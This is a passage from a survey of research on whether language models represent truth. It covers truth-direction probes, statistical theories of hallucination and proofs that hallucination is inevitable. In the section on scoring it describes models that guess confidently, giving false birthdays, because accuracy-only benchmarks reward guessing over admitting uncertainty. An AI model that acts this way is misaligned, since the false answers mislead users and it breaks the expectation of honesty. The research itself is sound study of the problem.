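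To check the hypothesis, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. Among the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed rate was 0.0009, about twice as high.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Labels of this kind usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so if an article accurately reported that a bomb did not explode, the explosion would be labeled certain-false. The clustering may therefore partly reflect articles about things that didn't happen, rather than articles that contain errors. The effect is also small. If one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is certain-false rises from about 2% to about 4%.

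#### The artificial data

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a simple artificial language in which the hypothesis holds perfectly. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise, both are random, as in "France Rome Japan Cairo". A hidden variable T, the "truth bit", is 1 for the correct examples and 0 for the random ones.

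The model never sees T, but inferring it helps to predict y′. Suppose ρ = 0.8. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores T must give "Tokyo" a probability of about 0.8 after "Japan" and keep 0.2 in reserve for all the random possibilities. If it inferred T from the first pair, it could put almost everything on "Tokyo" after "France Paris" and spread its probability evenly after "France Rome". When the number of attributes is large, the average reduction in loss approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

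H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.8, ignoring T adds 0.32 bits to the loss on each true example and 2.32 bits on each false one, an average of 0.72 bits. This average extra loss is greatest at ρ = 0.5, where it is one bit, and falls to zero when every example is true. Training therefore rewards a model for separating true from false examples even though the loss formula has no term for truth.

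#### Cancellation and normalisation

The simplest model they studied has a single layer, which combines contributions from the tokens so far. During training, the contributions of matching tokens become opposites. For example, "France" adds a component for Paris and subtracts one for France, while "Paris" adds a component for France and subtracts one for Paris. After "France Paris", these contributions cancel. After "France Rome", nothing cancels, and the model is left with Paris minus France plus Italy minus Rome.

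In symbols, the contribution of a pair is

ζ(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

where e marks the directions for input tokens, u marks the directions for predicted tokens, g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs, and the α and β coefficients are positive. If y = g(x), the two e terms point in opposite directions along the same line, and so do the two u terms. The squared length of ζ is therefore smaller for a true pair than for a false one, by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

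A linear probe can't yet use this difference, because the leftover components point in different directions for different facts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their model no linear boundary separates true from false pairs at the attribute token before normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. Normalisation shrinks a long vector more than a short one, so a component that all the vectors share ends up smaller in the longer ones. Suppose this shared component is 1, and the vector has length 1.4 after a true pair and 1.7 after a false one. Dividing by the length makes the shared component 0.71 after a true pair and 0.59 after a false one, so a probe could separate the two groups with a threshold of 0.65.

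The rescaling also affects the next prediction. After a true pair, the component for the remembered answer is larger, so the model puts more probability on that answer, whereas it spreads its probability more widely after a false pair. In this small model, one mechanism therefore produces both a truth signal and a change in confidence.

#### Two phases of training

Next, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ = 0.99. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts and gave the memorised answer nearly all the probability, even after a false pair. A linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after false pairs.

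The separation took longer to appear when false examples were rarer. It still appeared when one example in a thousand was false, but not when none were, although the simplified theory had predicted that it would appear then too. Small transformers trained on English sentences about a single kind of fact, such as where people work, went through the same phases.

#### Tests in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for these effects in existing models trained on ordinary text. They gave Meta's Llama-3-8B sentences about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model that continued any pattern in its context might behave the same way. When the researchers shifted the activations along the truth direction, the probability of the correct answer tended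 to rise even after false sentences, which suggests that the direction affects the output.

They examined versions of Pythia-6.9B, an openly released model, saved throughout training. The share of test facts that the model completed correctly rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 87.5% at the end. Over the same period, a probe that classified the preceding sentences as true or false improved from an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.83. Pythia learned to separate true from false more gradually than the small model did, and it began to do so before memorisation had levelled off. They found no sign that normalisation produced the separation in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as only one way a truth signal could arise.

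In the artificial language, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in training. If most examples had paired France with Rome, the same process would have marked "France Paris" as false. The data also contain no popular myths, because the program draws false attributes at random. The model therefore learns whether a statement agrees with the majority of its training data. This agreement indicates truth only if the facts shaped the data, and researchers can use implanted facts to test what happens when the data contradict the facts.

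### How words can be about the world

Agreement among texts is evidence about Bishop Stubbs only if the texts are about him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a lack of sensory contact with things doesn't prevent a model's own words from referring to them.

They imagine a student named Luke who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article that says Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel produced that proof, so Luke has said something false about Peano. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though he has never met Peano and his only substantial belief about him fits Gödel better. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would have said nothing about anyone.

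Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to can depend on its history and on other speakers, not only on the speaker's mind. For example, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to experts. A language model's training text also has this kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether a model belongs to the language community, and they leave it open. Membership might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can have one.

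Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models meet the conditions for reference, especially those trained further using human feedback. But they don't claim that such models have any conception of truth or falsity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is more cautious about the general argument. It warns that an inherited causal link to human language may not be enough for reference unless the model's internal states also acquire functions that involve the world.

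Luke could correct his mistake by reading more, since logic textbooks by several different authors would all credit the proof to Gödel.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with an even more isolated person, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates with others only through text on a screen. If he learns to converse, they expect most people to accept that he can refer to Peano. Like Luke, he could find out who proved the theorem by comparing what different people told him, with almost no help from any sensory experience beyond reading the text.

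### Maps and timelines from text

If text carries information about the world, researchers should be able to recover some of it from a model's activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran names through Llama-2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that the place names covered the world, the United States and New York City, and that a comparison with nonlinear probes indicated that the models represent location linearly.

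*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later examined the shape of these representations, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data for 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020. It used half of the works to fit a curve that represents release dates in the activations of the smallest Llama-2 model, and kept the other half for testing.

Researchers disagree about whether such results show that language models have a "world model", an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they behave. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested static word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. The embeddings reproduced much of the evidence about places and dates. Language models sometimes did substantially better, but mostly at assigning places to the right country and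 people to the right century. Their advantage was much smaller for the order of places within a country or people within a century, which a real map or timeline would show.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation based on how often words appear together. For two place names or two words for times, this depends mainly on how far apart the places or times are. That regularity is enough to produce map-like and timeline-like arrangements in a simple model of word associations.

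These findings weaken the case that models contain detailed maps, but they support the claim that text carries information about the world. Cities that are close together appear together in writing because their people trade, travel and fight wars with each other. If the cities were elsewhere, the pattern of words would be different. But the information is often coarse. An association between Stubbs and Victorian vocabulary would roughly date his death, but it wouldn't be enough to tell whether he died in 1896 or 1901.

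Evidence against world models also comes from testing whether a model can use what it has learned when the situation changes. *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn't Have a Coherent Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that even the best-performing language models don't form a true model of the world and its rules, so they can fail unexpectedly on similar tasks. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi directions in New York. The models almost always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets, and the models failed when they had to take detours.

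This is a serious problem for the idea that good prediction requires an accurate picture of the world, because a model can perform well on familiar routes without learning how the streets connect. It is less of a problem for the claim that text carries the relevant information. The taxi routes narrowed down the possible street maps more than the models' answers did, so training may have failed to extract information that the routes contained.

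### Worlds that leave the same text

No amount of training can recover a difference that left no trace in the text. Let W₁ and W₂ be two possible worlds that would produce the same text with the same probability. Bayes's rule then gives

P(W₁ | text) / P(W₂ | text) = P(W₁) / P(W₂)

If Stubbs had died in a railway accident, and his family, his doctor and the newspapers had still written exactly what they did, no learner could discover the accident from their words. The text would be the same in both worlds, so reading it would not change the odds between them.

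Critics of coherence theories of justification raise a similar worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the isolation objection. If coherence is only a relation among beliefs, a coherent system could have no connection to reality. Most coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. A collection of texts includes many reports close to someone's experience, such as diaries, court testimony and laboratory notes. A language model has to work out which reports these are, and it can't make new observations itself.

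The senses, like text, can fail to distinguish two different things. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before chemistry developed, people on the two planets could have written the same books. A learner with only those books couldn't tell which planet they came from, and drinking from the rivers wouldn't help. Chemical analysis would reveal the difference, and once chemists published their results, the books would differ too.

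Sensory data can still narrow the possibilities, because two worlds that produce the same text may look different. Someone in the bishop's bedroom in 1901 could have seen what is missing from the documents. But this advantage depends on being there at the time. A historian born a century later has a body, but if every surviving record is false in the same way, she will get the bishop's death wrong too.

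## The view that training and scoring produce the errors, not the missing body

A language model asked for an obscure birthday could answer "I don't know", but it often gives a date instead. In May 2025, researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

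*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces plausible but false answers to two causes. Training a model to match the statistics of text makes some false statements unavoidable, even if the text contains no errors. The tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), presents hallucination as a product of training and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". This statistical argument competes with the claim that the lack of a body explains the errors, because it accounts for them without mentioning a body.

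### Generating true statements and recognising them

The first half of the argument compares two tasks. It starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. In the "is it valid?" task, a classifier receives one statement at a time and labels it as valid or as an error. Half the time, the statement comes from the distribution that produced the training text, which by assumption contains only valid statements. Otherwise, it is picked at random from E.

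Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. A model that generated only valid statements, in the right proportions, would usually do well under this rule. So if a model does badly, it must also generate errors, unless its probabilities are out of line with the text. Kalai and colleagues prove that

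err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the rule mislabels. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

The factor of two comes from the way the test mixes statements. If the rule mislabels an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

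The rule mislabels valid statements as errors when the model gives them too little probability. If these statements make up a share q of the training distribution, they make up q/2 of the test, and a calibrated model also puts about q of its own output below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the output below the threshold consists of errors.

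A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose documents state the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often, and the training text covers 800 of them. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A calibrated model gives each of the 800 known birthdays a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people. Each of these gets about 0.00000274, just below the threshold of 0.00000275. The rule therefore labels every error correctly but also labels all 200 unseen birthdays as errors. Those birthdays make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. With δ at zero, the bound is 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

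The model could avoid all errors by repeating only the 800 birthdays it knows, which would make δ 0.2 and push the bound below zero. But this model would give the other 200 birthdays a probability of zero. Since the training loss is −log P, a single new document with one of them would make the loss infinite. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss. Training therefore tends to keep δ small by making the model generate errors.

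### Facts that appear only once

The example did not explain how the model came to reserve a fifth of its probability for people it had not read about. A real model has to estimate this share from its training text, and Alan Turing found a simple way to do so, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of past observations that were of things seen exactly once. We can see why by removing one document at random from a collection. The fact it states will be missing from the rest only if that fact appeared once in the collection.

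Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. They considered "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict, such as Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such statements in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the such statements it generates. They saw no similar statistical reason for errors on facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523.

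Their result covered models that generate text without a prompt and never decline to answer. The later work added questions and the answer "I don't know". In this version, the singleton rate sr is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a text in which 20% of birthday facts appear once, and conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is approximately right for very large collections. With ten billion examples and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees 19.3%. With a million, it guarantees only 7.7%, and with ten thousand it guarantees nothing.

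The errors in this result concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. A model may well memorise a birthday that appeared once. These singletons only indicate how many people's birthdays are missing from the data.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that a trained model can't depend on answers missing from its training data. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, and no learner, however intelligent, can predict such a draw better than chance. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

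The assumption that answers are random fits birthdays but not every fact. Far more Victorian bishops died in bed than on the railway, so a model that had never read about Stubbs could still guess how he died. Where the text offers clues like this, the error rate can be lower than the singleton rate suggests.

The result also fails to explain why models have often invented published articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Real articles usually appear in many places, including CVs, indexes and other articles' references, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical need for models to invent them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause may be how the model represents the information.

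They call this cause a "poor model", and it covers several kinds of error. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. In another example, DeepSeek-V3 answered in ten trials that DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds. The model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D.

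These errors went away without anyone giving a model senses. But a defender of the embodied view could argue that a model without a body is a "poor model" of the world. The theorem can't settle this, because it only relates a model's errors to how well its probabilities separate valid statements from errors, and doesn't identify what would improve that separation.

### Why guessing pays

The singleton bound applies to base models. Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it spreads its probability thinly over many answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training often fails to do this because of how developers score models.

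Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which Abbott quotes in a sceptical reply, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If the model guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

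If a wrong answer instead loses L points and "I don't know" still scores zero, a model that is correct with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L when it answers. This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score for a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
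| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

(The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which the Nature version uses.)

A model scored only on accuracy should always answer, no matter how unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for expressing uncertainty, while the tenth, WildBench, gives a little. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses, as students do in exams with such penalties.

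To see how the scoring rule affects a developer's choices, they tested four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 factual questions. They compared each model's usual answers with a simple method for avoiding errors, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this method lowered all four scores, with Gemini's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the questions stated a penalty of one point, it raised all four, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

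A developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would therefore reject a method that makes the model more reliable. The experiment is good evidence that this incentive exists, but weaker evidence that the incentive caused the errors of current models, because it didn't involve training any model under a different scoring rule. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work behind the preprint as "entirely theoretical".

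Another result complicates the incentive explanation. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. They guessed too often even though the instructions stated the penalty. Perhaps years of selection for accuracy have left them with a tendency to guess that an instruction can't undo, or perhaps they are poor at estimating their own chances of being right.

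### What this leaves for the body to explain

Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction or on transformers, the type of neural network that most language models use. They also allow the training data to include images. The 2026 version puts more emphasis on next-word prediction, but it has the same inequality, which does not depend on how the learner obtained its data.

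The argument should therefore hold for a robot too, provided the robot learns to match a distribution and its experience doesn't settle some facts. A camera and arms would not help it with the 200 missing birthdays, because a person's birthday isn't visible. It could ask the people or consult a register, but so could a program without a body. A robot would have an advantage with facts it could check on the spot, such as whether a gate is unlocked.

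Proponents of the embodied view can still use part of this argument, because the reduction traces errors to the difficulty of telling valid statements from plausible errors. This is close to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues mean by a missing "symmetry break". But the difficulty varies from fact to fact. In the birthday example, the model gives each of the 800 known dates a probability of 1/1,000 and every false date for those people a probability of zero. It separates true dates from false ones perfectly for those 800 people, but not at all for the other 200.

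Even for those 200, the model has some useful information. It can't tell which of the 365 dates is correct, but a probability spread over all of them looks very different from one concentrated on a single date. A model could use this difference to decide when to abstain.

The classifier in the theorem also uses only the model's output probabilities, so the theorem doesn't limit what the activations can contain. Kalai and Vempala consider their result consistent with studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal states. They expect that even an ideal, super-intelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text. This fits the control reading, in which a model may have a truth signal that doesn't control what it writes.

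Separating true statements from false ones would not by itself make a model accurate. Suppose a model gave each of the 1,000 true birthdays a probability 1% above the threshold and spread the remaining probability evenly over the 364,000 false ones, which would each fall just below the threshold. The rule would label every statement correctly, but over 99% of the statements the model generated would be false. Ordinary training would not produce this model, because it is badly calibrated, but the example shows that a model's probabilities can separate true statements from false ones without much effect on its output.

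A more promising argument for the embodied view is that people learn from consequences that language models don't face. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks", while language models are always taking a test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly argue that a model's mistakes have no consequences for it. But the hard knock in Kalai and colleagues' example is the embarrassment of making up a birthday, which depends more on other people than on the senses. If a model can learn the same lesson by losing points during training, it doesn't need a body to learn it.

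Researchers also define errors differently. *Innovation* (2026), which extends Kalai and Vempala's framework, explains that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in that framework whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. A robot that correctly reported seeing a bear on a beach would be hallucinating by this definition. Kalai and colleagues instead count plausible falsehoods as errors, and point out that their bound holds under both definitions if the training text is free of errors. Real text repeats popular myths, and a model that reproduces one makes an error only under Kalai and colleagues' definition.

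### Proofs that every model must hallucinate

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method could eliminate hallucination. They imagine a function f that gives the single correct answer to every possible input. They treat a language model as a computable function, one that a computer program can calculate, and say that it hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

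Their proof uses diagonalisation. They list the models as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and the inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂, …, then define f so that f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ(sᵢ) for every i. If h₅ answers "yes" to s₅, for example, the correct answer is "no". Each model is then wrong on at least one input. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they define f(sᵢ) to differ from the answers that all the models up to and including hᵢ give to sᵢ. The successive training stages of a single model also form a list, so for any computable model, whatever its architecture or training data, there is some f that it gets wrong at every stage of training.

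Because the proof is this general, it can't single out the lack of a body as the cause of errors. A program that controls a robot is also computable, and its input can include sensor readings. If human thought is computable, which philosophers dispute, then the proof applies to people as well. The proof also gives no reason to expect errors about Bishop Stubbs. It constructs the function f to disagree with the models, whereas the facts about his death do not depend on what any model would answer.

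The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer, because f(s) is the only correct output. Kalai and colleagues object that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The calculator system would be of limited use, and people would have to check its database, but it would not present a plausible falsehood as fact, even though it has no body.

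*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of Xu and colleagues' theorem. It allows several acceptable answers to each input and shows that a single assignment of acceptable answers can make every language model fail on infinitely many inputs. These failures can still be extremely rare in practice. For example, a model could fail on infinitely many questions, all longer than a million words, that perhaps nobody would ever ask.

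## Whether language models carry an internal signal of truth

Theorems about what a model writes don't show what happens inside it. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, the only distinction a model makes is between likely and unlikely continuations. If they are right, a probe that sorts true statements from false ones must be relying on likelihood or on some quirk of its training examples. It should then fail on new topics and phrasings, and get the answer backwards whenever the false statement is more likely. If text alone carries enough information, and training turns it into a truth direction roughly as Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, a probe trained on one set of statements should also work on others.

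### Training and checking a probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested whether a model's activations separate true sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in Australia". They used 1,594 such sentences, half of them true. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly released model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They recorded the activations at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. This gives a vector **h** of 4,096 numbers at each layer.

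After subtracting the average vector, they fitted a probe of the form

P(true) = σ(**w** · **h**), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

to 1,116 of the sentences. Fitting adjusts **w** so that the result is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. For example, if **w** · **h** is 3, the probe gives a probability of 0.95, and if it is −3, the probability is 0.05. They then tested the probe on the other 478 sentences. A simpler method skips the fitting and takes **w** to be the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

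A probe reads thousands of numbers per sentence, so it might find patterns unrelated to what the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Four types of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals that were held back from the probes' training. With the model's trained weights, all four scored 1.0. The signal therefore comes from the model's training and not from the probe.

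Likelihood is harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log-probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in, and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" added. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model assigns the highest probability to is France, so the most probable sentence is false.

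Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 texts that state no facts, to tell whether each text ended with the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These likelihood probes did well on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95. But they did worse than chance where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on true and false statements generally transferred much better than the likelihood probes. The activations therefore contain information about truth beyond likelihood. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a model has no "internal symmetry break" between true and false continuations.

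### The first probes

Early researchers tried to find a truth signal without using any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into a pair of statements, for example by answering "Are cats mammals?" with "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. Their probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

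(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which keeps the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

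These results suggested that a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. But a probe that detected which answer most people would give would satisfy the formula as well as one that detected the truth. The method also sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, and Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Some of the datasets contained questions about whether a review was positive or what topic an article was about, which a model can answer from the text it is given.

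Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) instead used labels to train a small neural network that classifies a model's activations on true and false statements about various topics (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, *Truth is Universal*, 2024).

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods on the model LLaMA-30B and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, for instance, failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark suggested that this may happen because a probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is in France" could succeed by detecting the close association between Paris and France. The same association is present in "Paris is not in France", which is false.

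Marks and Tegmark's own probes transferred further. They trained some on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the matching "smaller than" statements. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, although the two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction.

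Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing the activations would change the model's judgement. They gave the model a false translation of a Spanish word, asked whether it was true or false, and added the truth direction to the model's activations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction taken from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97. The direction taken from likelihood also had a substantial effect, scoring 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this, though truth and likelihood are hard to separate on the Spanish statements they used. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the truth direction affects the model's judgement than that it represents truth.

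### The problem of "not"

The failure on negated sentences could come from the probe, the model, or the layer being examined. Poulis and colleagues examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on ordinary sentences about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. When they applied it to sentences with "not", its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning it usually scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked well on both kinds of sentence.

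The reversal suggests that the early layers represent whether a city and a country belong together, and that later layers combine this with the word "not". Bürger and colleagues had found two directions in the activations, one that reverses for negated sentences and a general one that does not. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth each direction accounts for. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. A probe applied to an early layer can therefore score almost perfectly on simple sentences without detecting truth.

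Bao and colleagues put more emphasis on the model. In eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues concluded that the earlier failures came from the models rather than the probes.

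The trend is fairly convincing, but the test was lenient, since Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The models differ in age and training data as well as size. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of that model's failures might have disappeared a few layers later.

Another result supports the view that models also carry information about truth for sentences with "not". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) trained new probes on negated statements instead of reusing probes trained on affirmative ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the new probes separated true from false negated statements as well as the earlier probes had separated affirmative ones.

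### Beyond single facts

Poulis and colleagues tested how far the truth signal extends by using statements that require a model to work something out, not just recall one fact such as where Paris is. One example is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

With two cities in the list, probes were again nearly perfect, perhaps because the model could check each city. Performance dropped with three cities and changed little with four or five. On lists of five, probes trained on lists of that length reached an AUROC of 0.82, but probes trained on lists of two reached only 0.57. In arithmetic, the signal appeared in later layers than for facts about cities. It was strong for equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but much weaker for equations with two or three. Even probes trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on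 three-operation ones.

This might mean that the model has no general signal of truth for such statements, or that it hadn't computed the answer by the end of the sentence, which would leave little for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also looked only at the last token and only for linear directions.

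Transfer from arithmetic to cities was much better. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of city statements, one of them entirely negated, so its score on the negated set must have been above 0.85. Training on equations could not have taught the probe to detect associations between cities and countries. A probe that detected likelihood should have done badly on the negated sentences, assuming that they mislead this model as they do Llama-2-70B. The result is strong evidence that simple sums and simple facts share part of a signal.

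The signal also depends on the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the directions found without the question. In the Llama models, the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic work on statements about cities, but it did not make the probes reliable on the harder counting tasks in any model. There may therefore be several overlapping signals, some more general than others, as the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis proposes.

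Bao and colleagues trained their probes only on simple statements, then tested them on answers to trivia questions and to MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The probes did better than chance on both. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

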